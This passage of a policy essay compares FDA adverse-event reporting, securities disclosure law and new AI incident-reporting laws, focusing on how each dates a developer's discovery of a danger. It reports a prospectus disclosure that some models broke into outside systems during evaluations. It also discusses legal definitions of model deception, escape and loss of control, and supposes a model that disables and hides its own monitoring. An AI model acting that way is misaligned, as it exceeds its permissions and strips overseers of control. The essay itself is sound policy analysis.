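Device makers must also keep a file on each event, including all documentation of their deliberations over whether it was reportable. If a doctor, nurse or engineer reasonably concludes that the device was not to blame, the company need not report the event, but it must keep the information that person relied on. The manufacturer must keep the files for two years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer, and FDA staff may inspect and copy them. These files are the closest thing in the rules to a discovery record, because they preserve the warnings that a company dismissed.

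The device rules contain a limited duty to test. A report must include everything "reasonably known" to the manufacturer, which eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* defines to include anything the company could learn by analysing or testing the device. This constructive knowledge standard governs what goes into a report once the reporting clock has started, but does not require manufacturers to look for a first event.

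### How often companies report late

In 2015, Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic checked whether drug companies met the 15-day rule, using more than 1.6 million reports the companies had sent to the FDA over ten years. Andrews (2015) writes in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* that about 90% arrived on time. Some 160,000 were late, and almost 40,000 of those took more than six months.

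Reports of deaths were late more often than other reports. According to California Healthline's *Drugmakers Failed To Report Within 15 Days Serious Side Effects*, about 88% of reports involving a death were on time, compared with about 91% of the others. Almost 6% of death reports took more than 90 days, compared with 4% of the others. Fatal cases may take longer to investigate, so the gap does not prove that companies hide deaths. But the rule allows no extra time for that, and the researchers saw no practical reason for delays of several months. Marinovic concluded that either the rule was unreasonable or the FDA enforced it weakly.

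These figures probably make the companies look more punctual than they were, because the researchers had to measure each delay from the date of receipt the company entered. According to Andrews, a company can avoid the deadline by entering a later date or by rating a reaction as not serious, and the FDA has sent warning letters about both practices.

Device makers seem to do no better. A study in the *BMJ* covered about 4.4 million device reports from September 2019 to December 2022. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that 71% were on time, 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% took longer. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, so they could not be classified as on time or late. Without those, about 84% were on time. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

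One company named in the study, Becton Dickinson, disputed that its reports were late. Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) quotes its spokesperson, who said the reports came from a review of 2 million service records, dating to 2018, in connection with a March 2020 inspection, and not from customer complaints the company had held back. That may be true, but employees presumably wrote or handled many of those records when they were new. If a record reasonably suggested a dangerous malfunction, under the any-employee definition the company became aware of it at that time. An AI developer with years of unread test logs could face the same dispute.

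The drug company Roche had a backlog too. In June 2012 the European Medicines Agency announced that inspectors from the UK's medicines regulator had found about 80,000 reports that Roche had never assessed to see whether it should pass them on. Roche had collected them through a support programme for patients in the United States. They included 15,161 reports of deaths, and the agency did not know whether Roche's drugs had caused any of the deaths, since many of the patients were seriously ill. A later European review found no reason to change its view of the drugs' overall benefits and risks. But the backlog shows that a company can receive a lot of information without learning from it. If the reporting clock had started only when Roche made a decision about a report, it would never have started for these. Counting from the date of receipt exposes this kind of failure, because that date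 exists even if nobody reads the report.

Companies' delays are also only part of the total. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time from the start of a reaction to the FDA's receipt of the report. For three drugs with previously unknown side effects, the median ranged from 173 to about 328 days. A 15-day limit doesn't help when a doctor never reports a reaction, and most reactions are never reported. A review of 37 studies, cited in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, put the median rate of under-reporting at 94%.

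### Reports that tell the regulator little

Trial sponsors, by contrast, send the FDA many urgent reports that aren't useful. For *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), Jonathan Jarow, Sean Khozin and other FDA officials checked a random sample of 160 urgent reports submitted in 2015 against the agency's criteria. According to Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, 54% concerned reactions that the sponsor's own documents already listed. Only 38 reports met all three criteria, and 16 of those described events expected in such patients anyway, which leaves 22 useful reports, or 14% of the sample.

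The FDA's cancer office alone received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year between 2006 and 2014. If the sample is typical, its staff had to read about seven to find one that mattered. The officials named liability, unclear thresholds and differences between countries' rules as causes of the useless reports. Liability encourages over-reporting because a sponsor loses very little by sending a useless report, but may have to defend itself in court if it withholds one that later turns out to matter.

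The 2010 rule was meant to reduce over-reporting. Its history is directly relevant to the "cannot rule out" findings that AI developers now publish, because the FDA had proposed in 2003 to require a report whenever a sponsor could not rule out that the drug had caused a reaction. The agency acknowledged that this might bring in many reports about events that a patient's disease had very probably caused. Companies objected strongly, and the FDA adopted the present test, which requires some evidence that points to the drug. Jarow and his colleagues still found a slight increase in reports after the rule took effect. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) announced further guidance, which, according to RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), again aims to reduce over-reporting.

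In its 2003 proposal, the FDA also wanted sponsors that were slow to obtain the basic facts of a case to include a dated history of their efforts in the report. Companies replied that this history would add no value, would be a burden, and might create legal risk in litigation. The FDA agreed about the burden and the lack of value and dropped the idea, without mentioning the legal risk in its reasons. It relied instead on the safety records that sponsors must keep for at least two years after approval, which it can audit.

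### How far the comparison holds

A drug reaction happens to a patient whether or not the company wants to know about it, and someone outside the company sees it and can record the day they reported it. That person can also report directly to the FDA, although few do. Ma said that roughly 30,000 of 640,000 reports in 2013 were made this way. A dangerous AI capability usually comes to light in the developer's own tests, so no patient or doctor has a separate record of the date, and if the developer never runs the test, there may be nothing to report. If the drug rule were applied unchanged to AI, developers would face a strict deadline once they received information but could decide how much information to receive by choosing which tests to run. How much this would discourage testing is a separate question, but the marketed-drug rule does nothing to prevent it.

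Clinical trials are a closer parallel to AI development because the sponsor designs the study, collects the data and is usually the first to see a pattern. The closest parallel is the rule for animal and laboratory tests. Sponsors must report any finding from these tests that suggests a significant risk, whoever ran the test, even though no patient has been harmed and the finding is only a warning about what the drug might do to people.

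The history of gadodiamide, a contrast agent for medical scans, suggests why the date of an early test matters. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* recounts that in 2010 lawyers discovered a manufacturer's 1993 report of systemic fibrosis, scarring of tissue throughout the body, in mice given the drug. We know the date of that warning only because the report survived and someone had a reason to look for it.

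The trial rules show how to date a finding, but they work as well as they do partly because sponsors must run trials to win approval. An AI developer has no equivalent reason to produce evidence against its own product unless a law requires tests before release.

Several details of the drug rules would transfer to AI with little change. The four facts required for a valid drug report have obvious counterparts: an identifiable model version, an identifiable test, a result, and a named person who saw it. An AI rule could also borrow the definition of "unexpected". A drug's sponsor compares each reaction with a brochure written in advance, and a reaction still counts as unexpected if the brochure warns only that drugs of this class can cause it. Similarly, a developer would have to report a capability more severe than those it had already disclosed for that model, even if it had once written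 that advanced models may help attackers. Repetitive results would not need urgent reports and could go into a periodic report instead.

Useless reports might be less of a problem for AI than for drugs, since there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers compared with thousands of drug trials. But automated tests can produce hundreds of odd results, and a developer afraid of lawsuits would have the same motive as a drug company to report them all. The FDA's experience is another reason to tie any "cannot rule out" trigger to a score set before the test.

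The word "receipt" would need the most care. A drug company receives a telephone call, but an AI developer's own computers generate its evidence. If writing a log counted as receipt, Tarn, the invented AI developer, would have received its evidence on 9 March, and a seven-day deadline would have passed on 16 March, before any employee had looked at the log. The device rule handles this better because it requires an employee to have the information. But under that rule unread logs don't start the clock, so a law would also need to set a deadline for reading them.

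With that change, the two clocks from drug trials fit Tarn fairly well. Tarn's report of 17 April would have met the 15-day clock, counted from the committee's decision, with a day to spare. It would also have met the device makers' 30-day limit, which would have run from the engineer's sighting on 20 March to 19 April. The seven-day clock for the most serious cases, also counted from that sighting, would have required the report by 27 March, the day Tarn gave its first customers access to the model.

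## How securities law times disclosure

A drug company that reports a side effect to the FDA may also have to tell its investors, but securities law times that disclosure differently. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, sets no deadline that runs from the date a company discovers a danger. Companies must disclose certain facts that matter to investors, and they must not mislead anyone who buys or sells their shares. The discovery date serves mostly as evidence of whether a company knew a statement was misleading when it made it.

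### Silence and half-truths

Listed companies need not publish everything they know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), shareholders sued a company whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. Macquarie had not discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, and its shares fell 41% when it announced a drop in storage contracts. An SEC rule requires companies to describe known trends that are likely to affect their revenue. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that breaking that rule by pure silence is not fraud under Rule 10b-5(b). Shareholders suing under that provision must identify a statement that the silence made misleading. The SEC can still enforce the disclosure rule.

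A listed AI developer that says nothing about a dangerous result is less exposed to shareholder lawsuits than one that publishes a reassuring summary that omits it. If Tarn had told investors on 27 March that its new model had done well in safety testing, without mentioning the 14 attack tasks the model solved, that statement would have been a half-truth.

The law is stricter about a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material fact that the company should have included but didn't. They don't have to prove that the company knew its statement was wrong. Courts judge the document as of the day it took effect, so a discovery counts only if it was made by then. A flat claim that a model cannot write working attacks would be false if a log showed otherwise, even if nobody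 had read the log. A statement of belief is harder to challenge.

### When a finding becomes material

Both kinds of lawsuit concern only material facts, meaning those that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider important. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges to decide whether a possible event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. Basic had denied three times that it was in merger talks, and then it merged. It argued that talks became material only once the two sides had agreed on price and structure, but the Court rejected that test.

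The three rounds of tests on Tarn 5 show how this works. Suppose Tarn is a listed company and would have to postpone the release if the model crossed the threshold for cyberattacks. The expected loss is the chance that the model is over the threshold multiplied by the cost of postponement, expressed here as a share of Tarn's market value.

| Date of test | Chance of being over the threshold | Expected loss if postponement costs 10% | Expected loss if postponement costs 2% |
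|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 0.19 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 15 June | 0.67 | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| 6 July | 0.99 | 9.9% | 2.0% |

The Court set no numerical cut-off. If a judge used 5%, an accounting rule of thumb that SEC staff have warned companies not to rely on alone, an expensive postponement would have made the finding material on 15 June, four weeks before Tarn's committee decided anything. If the postponement were cheap, the finding would never become material, no matter how sure Tarn was, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

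### Proving what a company knew

A fraud claim under Rule 10b-5 also requires scienter, meaning that the company intended to deceive investors or, in most courts, was reckless about deceiving them. Executives seldom admit this, so shareholders try to prove it with dated emails, memos and minutes that contradict what the company was telling the public.

Shareholders who sue a developer for securities fraud have to start without most of its internal records. Since 1995, federal law has required their complaint to set out facts that support a strong inference of scienter, the state of mind required for fraud. The law also normally suspends litigation discovery until a judge has ruled on the complaint. Shareholders therefore build their first case from leaks, former employees and news reports. A record of when the developer learned of a dangerous capability would not help them at that stage if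 it were kept only in the developer's files.

*Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of Matrixx's sales. According to the complaint, a doctor called Matrixx in 1999 about patients who had lost their sense of smell. In September 2002, the company's head of research told a university scientist that other customers had complained and that Matrixx had done no studies of its own. A year later, Matrixx learned that researchers were about to present the cases of eleven users, and told the researchers not to use its name. In October 2003, it announced that Zicam was "poised for growth". When news of the complaints broke in early 2004, Matrixx issued a press release suggesting that studies had cleared the product.

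Matrixx argued that so few cases could not be material because they were not statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because doctors, regulators and investors all act on weaker evidence. It added that a handful of complaints would not always be material, and that their source and context matter. The dates were important to scienter because the 2002 call showed that Matrixx knew it had no studies well before it implied that it did. An AI developer likewise could not safely keep a worrying result from investors merely because 20 tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, at least while it was praising the model's safety.

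Companies often try to protect themselves by listing what might go wrong, but that fails if they describe something as a possibility after it has happened. In March 2018 Google found a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data for about three years. Shareholders alleged that an internal memo warned senior executives that disclosure would bring regulators' attention. In April and July, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the case go ahead in 2021, even though Google had fixed the bug before Alphabet filed those reports. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. The memo was valuable evidence because it established that executives knew by a particular date, before the next report to investors.

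The same court went further in a 2023 ruling on Facebook. The company's annual report for 2016 warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data, when Facebook already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, which had not yet occurred. The Ninth Circuit held that the warning could still mislead investors. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the appeal in November 2024 without ruling on it. Courts elsewhere may disagree, and some have treated risk factors as statements only about the future.

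In the states where the Ninth Circuit's rulings apply, a developer would have to compare its risk factors with its test results before every filing. The statement "Our models could develop dangerous cyber capabilities" is a fair warning on 19 March, the day before Tarn's engineer opens the log, but arguably misleading on 21 March. A court would still ask whether anyone responsible for the filing knew what she had seen.

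### The four-day rule for cyber incidents

The SEC requires companies to report certain events promptly on a short form called the 8-K, and in 2023 it added cyberattacks to the list. Before that rule, Yahoo took nearly two years to disclose a major breach. Within days of a December 2014 intrusion, its security staff knew that hackers had taken the personal data of hundreds of millions of users, which they called the company's "crown jewels". Yahoo's filings continued to describe breaches only as a risk, and it didn't tell the public until September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. In 2018 the company that remained after the sale paid a $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

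Under the new rule, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a company must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A company in Yahoo's position could postpone that decision, so the SEC (2023) also required companies to decide "without unreasonable delay". It said a company would violate this requirement if it put off a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, lengthened its internal deadlines for rating an incident, or changed the criteria for telling management. A company also may not wait for a complete investigation if it already knows enough to judge whether the incident is material, as it often will early on if attackers have taken its most important data.

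The SEC set the deadline to run from a company's decision that an incident is material, rather than from its discovery of the incident. Most companies can't judge materiality on the first day, and a deadline that expired before they could do so would produce false alarms and mispriced shares. The period of four business days matched the standard for other 8-K reports. The SEC had first proposed that companies decide "as soon as reasonably practicable", but softened the wording after companies objected that it would push them into premature conclusions.

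The SEC had also proposed that each report state when the company discovered the incident. One commenter objected that this would confuse investors if an old incident had only recently turned out to be serious. The final rule instead requires companies to describe the material aspects of the incident's "nature, scope, and timing". Investors may therefore learn when an incident happened without learning how long the company took to judge whether it was material.

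Disputes about late reporting will now usually be about the decision. If a rule like Item 1.05 had covered dangerous capabilities, Tarn's report on Tarn 5 would have been due on Friday 17 July, four business days after its committee decided. It would have been due on 5 June if the deadline had run from the engineer's first sighting. To show that the six-week difference was unreasonable, the SEC would need to know when staff saw each result, whom they told and when the committee could have met, and the company holds all of that information. The discovery date therefore still matters when the deadline runs from the decision, but someone has to investigate to find it.

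Rules written to protect people other than investors tend to set disclosure deadlines from the date a problem is discovered. When someone steals medical records, a federal health rule requires the organisation that held them to notify patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. The requirement doesn't depend on whether the theft affects a company's share price, because patients need to protect themselves either way.

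The SEC had less success against a company that disclosed quickly. SolarWinds learned on 12 December 2020 that attackers had hidden malicious code in software it supplied to thousands of customers, and it filed an 8-K on 14 December. In 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown. One of its claims was that the filing described exploitation of the code as only a possibility, when SolarWinds already had reason to link the code to earlier attacks on customers. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim and most of the others, noting that the company had been at an early stage of its investigation. He allowed a fraud claim over an older security statement on the company's website, which internal assessments allegedly contradicted. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether that statement was fraudulent.

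These cases suggest that courts forgive imprecision in the first days after a discovery more readily than reassuring statements that a company leaves in place for years. A dated record could help an honest developer by proving how little it knew when it first spoke.

Companies continue to press for a looser rule. In an April 2026 letter, five financial trade associations urged the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it considerably (summarised in Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*).

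### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after what AP (2026) described as the biggest public stock offering ever. On 26 October, the company had published its prospectus, the part of the registration statement meant for investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335.

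Some of these disclosures describe events that had already occurred. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to escape oversight. If the company had written only that its models "could" break into outside systems, shareholders could have made the same argument as in the Alphabet and Facebook cases.

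Other passages concern whether Anthropic can discover dangers at all. Ortutay quotes a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports another warning that models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, so the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline".

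Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Mills called it "unusually candid", but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger considerably. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Both can be right, since a filing can contain stronger warnings than any before it and still understate what its authors believe.

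As a listed company, Anthropic must now file regular reports that update its risk factors, and 8-Ks when particular events occur. No item on the 8-K form covers the discovery of a dangerous capability. According to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*, Item 1.05 applies to an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises information systems or the data on them. A test that shows a model can write working attacks is authorised and involves no break-in. The theft of a model's weights from Anthropic would count if it was material. A break-in by one of its models at another company probably would not, because the rule covers the reporting company's own systems and data. The other company might have to report the break-in if it was listed.

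If Anthropic's staff found that a new model had crossed a critical threshold, securities law would not by itself require the company to announce this within any fixed number of days, but it would limit what the company could say in the meantime. Anthropic publishes a lot about the safety of its models, and investors can now check each of those statements against its internal records.

If the finding was material, staff could not lawfully trade on it either. A discovery record would be useful to the SEC here because it lists who knew about the finding and the hour they learned of it.

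Private developers have fewer disclosure duties. OpenAI was still private when it reached its findings about Astra in August 2026, so it owed the public no 8-K or annual report. The ban on fraud does apply to private companies that sell shares, and the SEC used it in 2018 against Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed. But investors in private companies are mostly funds and employees, who may receive information that nobody else sees. Google's parent, Alphabet, is listed, but it is so large that a finding about a single model would have to be very costly to affect its share price.

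### Harm to people who own no shares

A duty to investors protects other people only when a danger to them would also lower the share price enough to matter. That will often be true for a frontier developer. Anthropic tells investors that a serious incident involving any company's model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. According to Nolan, it also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

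But shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose Tarn is worth $200 billion, and there is a 1% chance that criminals will use its model to do $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $50 billion. Even if the attack would wipe out the company, the expected loss to shareholders is only $2 billion, or 1% of their investment. Under the 5% test used earlier, that risk would not be material.

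Investors might even welcome the capability, because a model that can find flaws in well-protected software is also a better product for the people who defend that software. The share price could rise on the announcement.

The SEC has moved away from using disclosure for wider purposes. When the SEC (2026) proposed rescinding its climate disclosure rules in May, its chairman, Paul Atkins, said materiality should be the agency's "North Star" and disclosure duties should not in practice dictate how companies behave. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

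Investor disclosure is also the wrong channel for some warnings, because an 8-K reaches attackers at the same moment as shareholders. Item 1.05 therefore lets companies leave out technical details that would hinder their response. It also lets the Attorney General delay a report that would endanger national security or public safety, usually for no more than 120 days in total. The SEC also told companies that they may warn the government and similar businesses immediately after discovering an incident, and that doing so doesn't count as deciding the incident is material. An AI developer would need the same freedom, since the people who can fix a vulnerable system should hear about the danger well before investors do.

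Anthropic has a formal duty to people who own none of its shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty sets no deadline for disclosure. Only stockholders can sue to enforce it, and in a listed company they need up to $2 million worth of shares to do so. A hospital that criminals had attacked with one of Anthropic's models could not use this duty to find out what the company knew or when.

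## What AI laws and bills require to be dated, kept and reported

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain dangers to a public authority within days, regardless of the effect on the share price. Two bills in Congress would do the same across the United States. Of these six measures, only one, a bill in Congress, would require developers to report a dangerous capability within days and give the date they discovered it.

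California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces its section on reporting. The reporting rules in New York's RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), apply from 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect on the same day. The two bills, both from the U.S. House of Representatives, are Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with it.

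| Measure | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Capabilities or incidents | Must the report give the discovery date? | What the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Incidents | No, only the incident's date | Text redacted from published documents: 5 years |
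| New York, RAISE Act | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Incidents | No, only the incident's date | The reporting section sets no period |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Incidents | No, only the incident's date | Audit report: while a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years. Redacted text: 5 years |
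| EU, AI Act and Code | Becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Incidents; capabilities go into documentation | No, only the incident's start and end dates | Incident records: 5 years. Model documentation: 10 years after release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Incidents | No, but the regulator could add it | As in Illinois |
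| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Knowing, or reasonably believing, that reportable activity has occurred | 7 days, or less if imminent | Both | Yes, or an approximate period | No period |

### Incidents and capabilities

The three state laws require reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois took its four-part definition almost word for word from California. The first part is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and the second is loss of control of a model with the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth, the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm, is a model's deception of its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially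 increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Tarn, the invented developer whose model solved 14 of 20 attack tasks, would have had nothing to report under this definition, because the model deceived nobody and attacked no real system. California's legislature seems to have wanted reports to cover more. The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that incident reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But a capability that emerges in a test doesn't have to be reported as an incident until it leads to harm or deception.

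There are good reasons to require reports only of incidents. Incidents are usually easier to recognise than capabilities, and the FDA's experience with drug trials shows that a vague reporting trigger can quickly overwhelm an office with useless reports. States also learn about capabilities in other ways. Illinois, for example, will require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a model. But those summaries are little help when a company has already used the model internally for months.

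Moran's bill would cover capabilities directly. A developer would have to report any ability that could materially help attackers strike important software or infrastructure, if this could seriously endanger national security or public safety. It would also have to report abilities that would help people acquire chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons they couldn't otherwise get, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm. The bill exempts some misbehaviour that testers deliberately provoke, such as resisting shutdown, but not hacking or weapons abilities, so Tarn's benchmark result could have to be reported.

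Some of the wording would cause problems. The reporting period starts when the developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred", but a capability, unlike a theft, does not occur on a particular day. The ability to speed up or automate AI research is reportable only if the model has shown it "when unprompted". Almost every evaluation begins with a prompt, so a developer could argue that its own tests never produce reportable evidence of that ability.

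The FRONTIER Act covers only incidents but defines them more broadly than California and Illinois do. It drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury, so a model's escape would count even if nobody was hurt.

### When the clocks start

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. The reporting section doesn't define "discovering", which could mean any of the four triggers described earlier, from an employee first seeing a signal to a committee making a decision.

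It is also unclear whether a developer discovers a critical safety incident when it sees the event or when it decides that the event qualifies. An engineer may see on a Monday that a model has disabled its monitor, and the company may then take three weeks to decide whether this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company could say that it discovered the incident only at the end of those three weeks.

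Even a committee analysis for the California State Assembly was imprecise about when the reporting period starts, describing the deadline as 15 days "of the incident". On that reading, a developer that took three weeks to notice an incident would have broken the law before it knew the incident had happened.

New York sets a shorter deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, "or" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. A court would probably count from whichever comes first, because letting a developer choose the later date would make the second starting point almost useless. Illinois avoided this dispute by not using a determination as a starting point.

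LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes on the Illinois bill of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and many of its duties begin in 2028. The section on incident reports has no separate start date, so it presumably applies from January 2027.

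"Reasonable belief" is modeled on a federal law about cyberattacks, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explained the phrase when it proposed regulations in April 2024. A company may need some preliminary analysis to rule out a harmless cause, but CISA thought this should usually take hours rather than days. It expected technical specialists to do this without waiting for executives.

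If state officials read their own laws the same way, the discovery date would be close to when the engineer made the observation and well before the committee's decision. AI developers could fairly reply that their judgement is harder, because a company can see that criminals have locked its network, while deciding whether a model's deception has raised the risk of catastrophe requires a prediction.

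These laws also differ in wording that could matter in court. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use the time when the developer learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, while CIRCIA and Moran's bill use the time when the company reasonably holds that belief. Under the second wording, a developer whose staff had all the facts but refused to draw the conclusion could argue that it did not yet hold the belief. The refusal would make no difference under the first wording, which depends on the facts the developer had learned.

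Even so, the deadline for Tarn 5, the later model that went through three rounds of tests, would have depended on what "reasonable belief" means. If it means more likely than not, Moran's seven days would have started on 15 June and ended on 22 June. If it means 95% confidence, the report would have been due on 13 July. If Tarn had persuaded a judge that it believed nothing until its committee met, the report would have been due on 20 July, four weeks after the earliest of these deadlines.

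### Deadlines that nobody can check

Suppose a model that Tarn uses internally switches off part of its own monitoring on 2 May 2027 and hides the change. An engineer sees this in a log on 10 May. On 24 May the head of security concludes it was a critical safety incident, and on 7 June Tarn reports it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The state asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Tarn truthfully gives the date as 2 May.

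The office can see that 36 days have passed, but it can't tell whether Tarn broke the law, because the deadline depends on when Tarn discovered the incident. If Tarn discovered it on 24 May, the report was due on 8 June and arrived a day early, but if Tarn discovered it on 10 May, the report was due on 25 May and arrived 13 days late.

New York's deadline is so short that Tarn would have missed it on either date. But its reports cover the same four questions, so a company that really had learned of the incident on 5 June, and was on time, would have filed an identical report. Leaving out the date of discovery is also unfair to developers that report promptly, because one that reports two days after noticing a problem looks no better than one that waited a month.

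All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so outsiders can't use them to find the missing information. California's office must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year from January 2027, and New York will follow in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. These publications could include the number of incidents, but the reports behind them won't show how long companies waited. The study of late drug reports was possible only because every report to the FDA had a date of receipt.

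*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to manage and disclose risks and gives government the power to verify their claims. Ziosi adds that California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The discovery date is a good example of the missing information. An investigator could demand Tarn's internal messages, but would first need a reason to suspect that the report was late, and a 36-day gap is weak evidence of that.

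A regulator could close much of this gap by adding a question to the form. The FRONTIER Act would let the responsible Commerce Department official require additional information by regulation. CISA proposed asking companies for both the date a cyber incident began and the date they detected it. The state legislators who borrowed the idea of reasonable belief did not ask for the detection date.

Under Moran's bill, each report would have to give the date on which the developer discovered the relevant information, or the "approximate period". Sometimes an approximate period is all a developer can honestly give, but it weakens a seven-day deadline. A report that Tarn filed on 1 April, dating its discovery to the second half of March, would be on time if the true date was 25 March or later, and late if it was earlier.

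Breaking the rules could bring a penalty of up to $2 million, and each further day would be a separate offence, so a developer would have a strong reason to prefer the vaguer answer. The bill would keep these reports out of most legal proceedings against the developer, but the government could still use them to enforce the deadline.

### What developers must keep

A stated discovery date is only as reliable as the records supporting it, and American retention rules mostly cover finished documents. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year and keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. If it redacts part of a document it publishes under the law, it must keep the redacted text for five years. California has the same rule. The FRONTIER Act would adopt both Illinois retention periods and also require developers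 to send the government an unredacted copy.

Because a raw test log is neither an audit report nor a redacted passage, Tarn could delete its log of 9 March a month later without breaking any of these retention rules, if no lawsuit or investigation was expected. The auditors in Illinois might not notice, because they check compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency, and the 72-hour deadline is in a different section.

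New York came closest to requiring something like a discovery record. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind their safety assessments "as and when reasonably possible". Developers had to include enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep the records while the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

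The resulting amendment appears to have dropped the duty to record tests, and the reporting section that takes effect in January 2027 contains nothing like it. A record made at the time of each test would have given investigators a log date, and its detail about methods would have helped them judge whether a low score reflected a weak model or weak elicitation. The record alone would not have established the discovery date, because the duty did not require companies to record who saw a result or when.

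Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce inspect a developer's records and order it to produce any it had left out. But the bill sets no period for keeping records, so a developer could delete them before anyone asked. CISA's cyber proposal is better on this point because it would require a company to preserve items such as log entries and forensic images from the day it formed a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred until two years after its last report. The company would therefore have to determine when it formed that belief.

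### Summaries of risk from internal use

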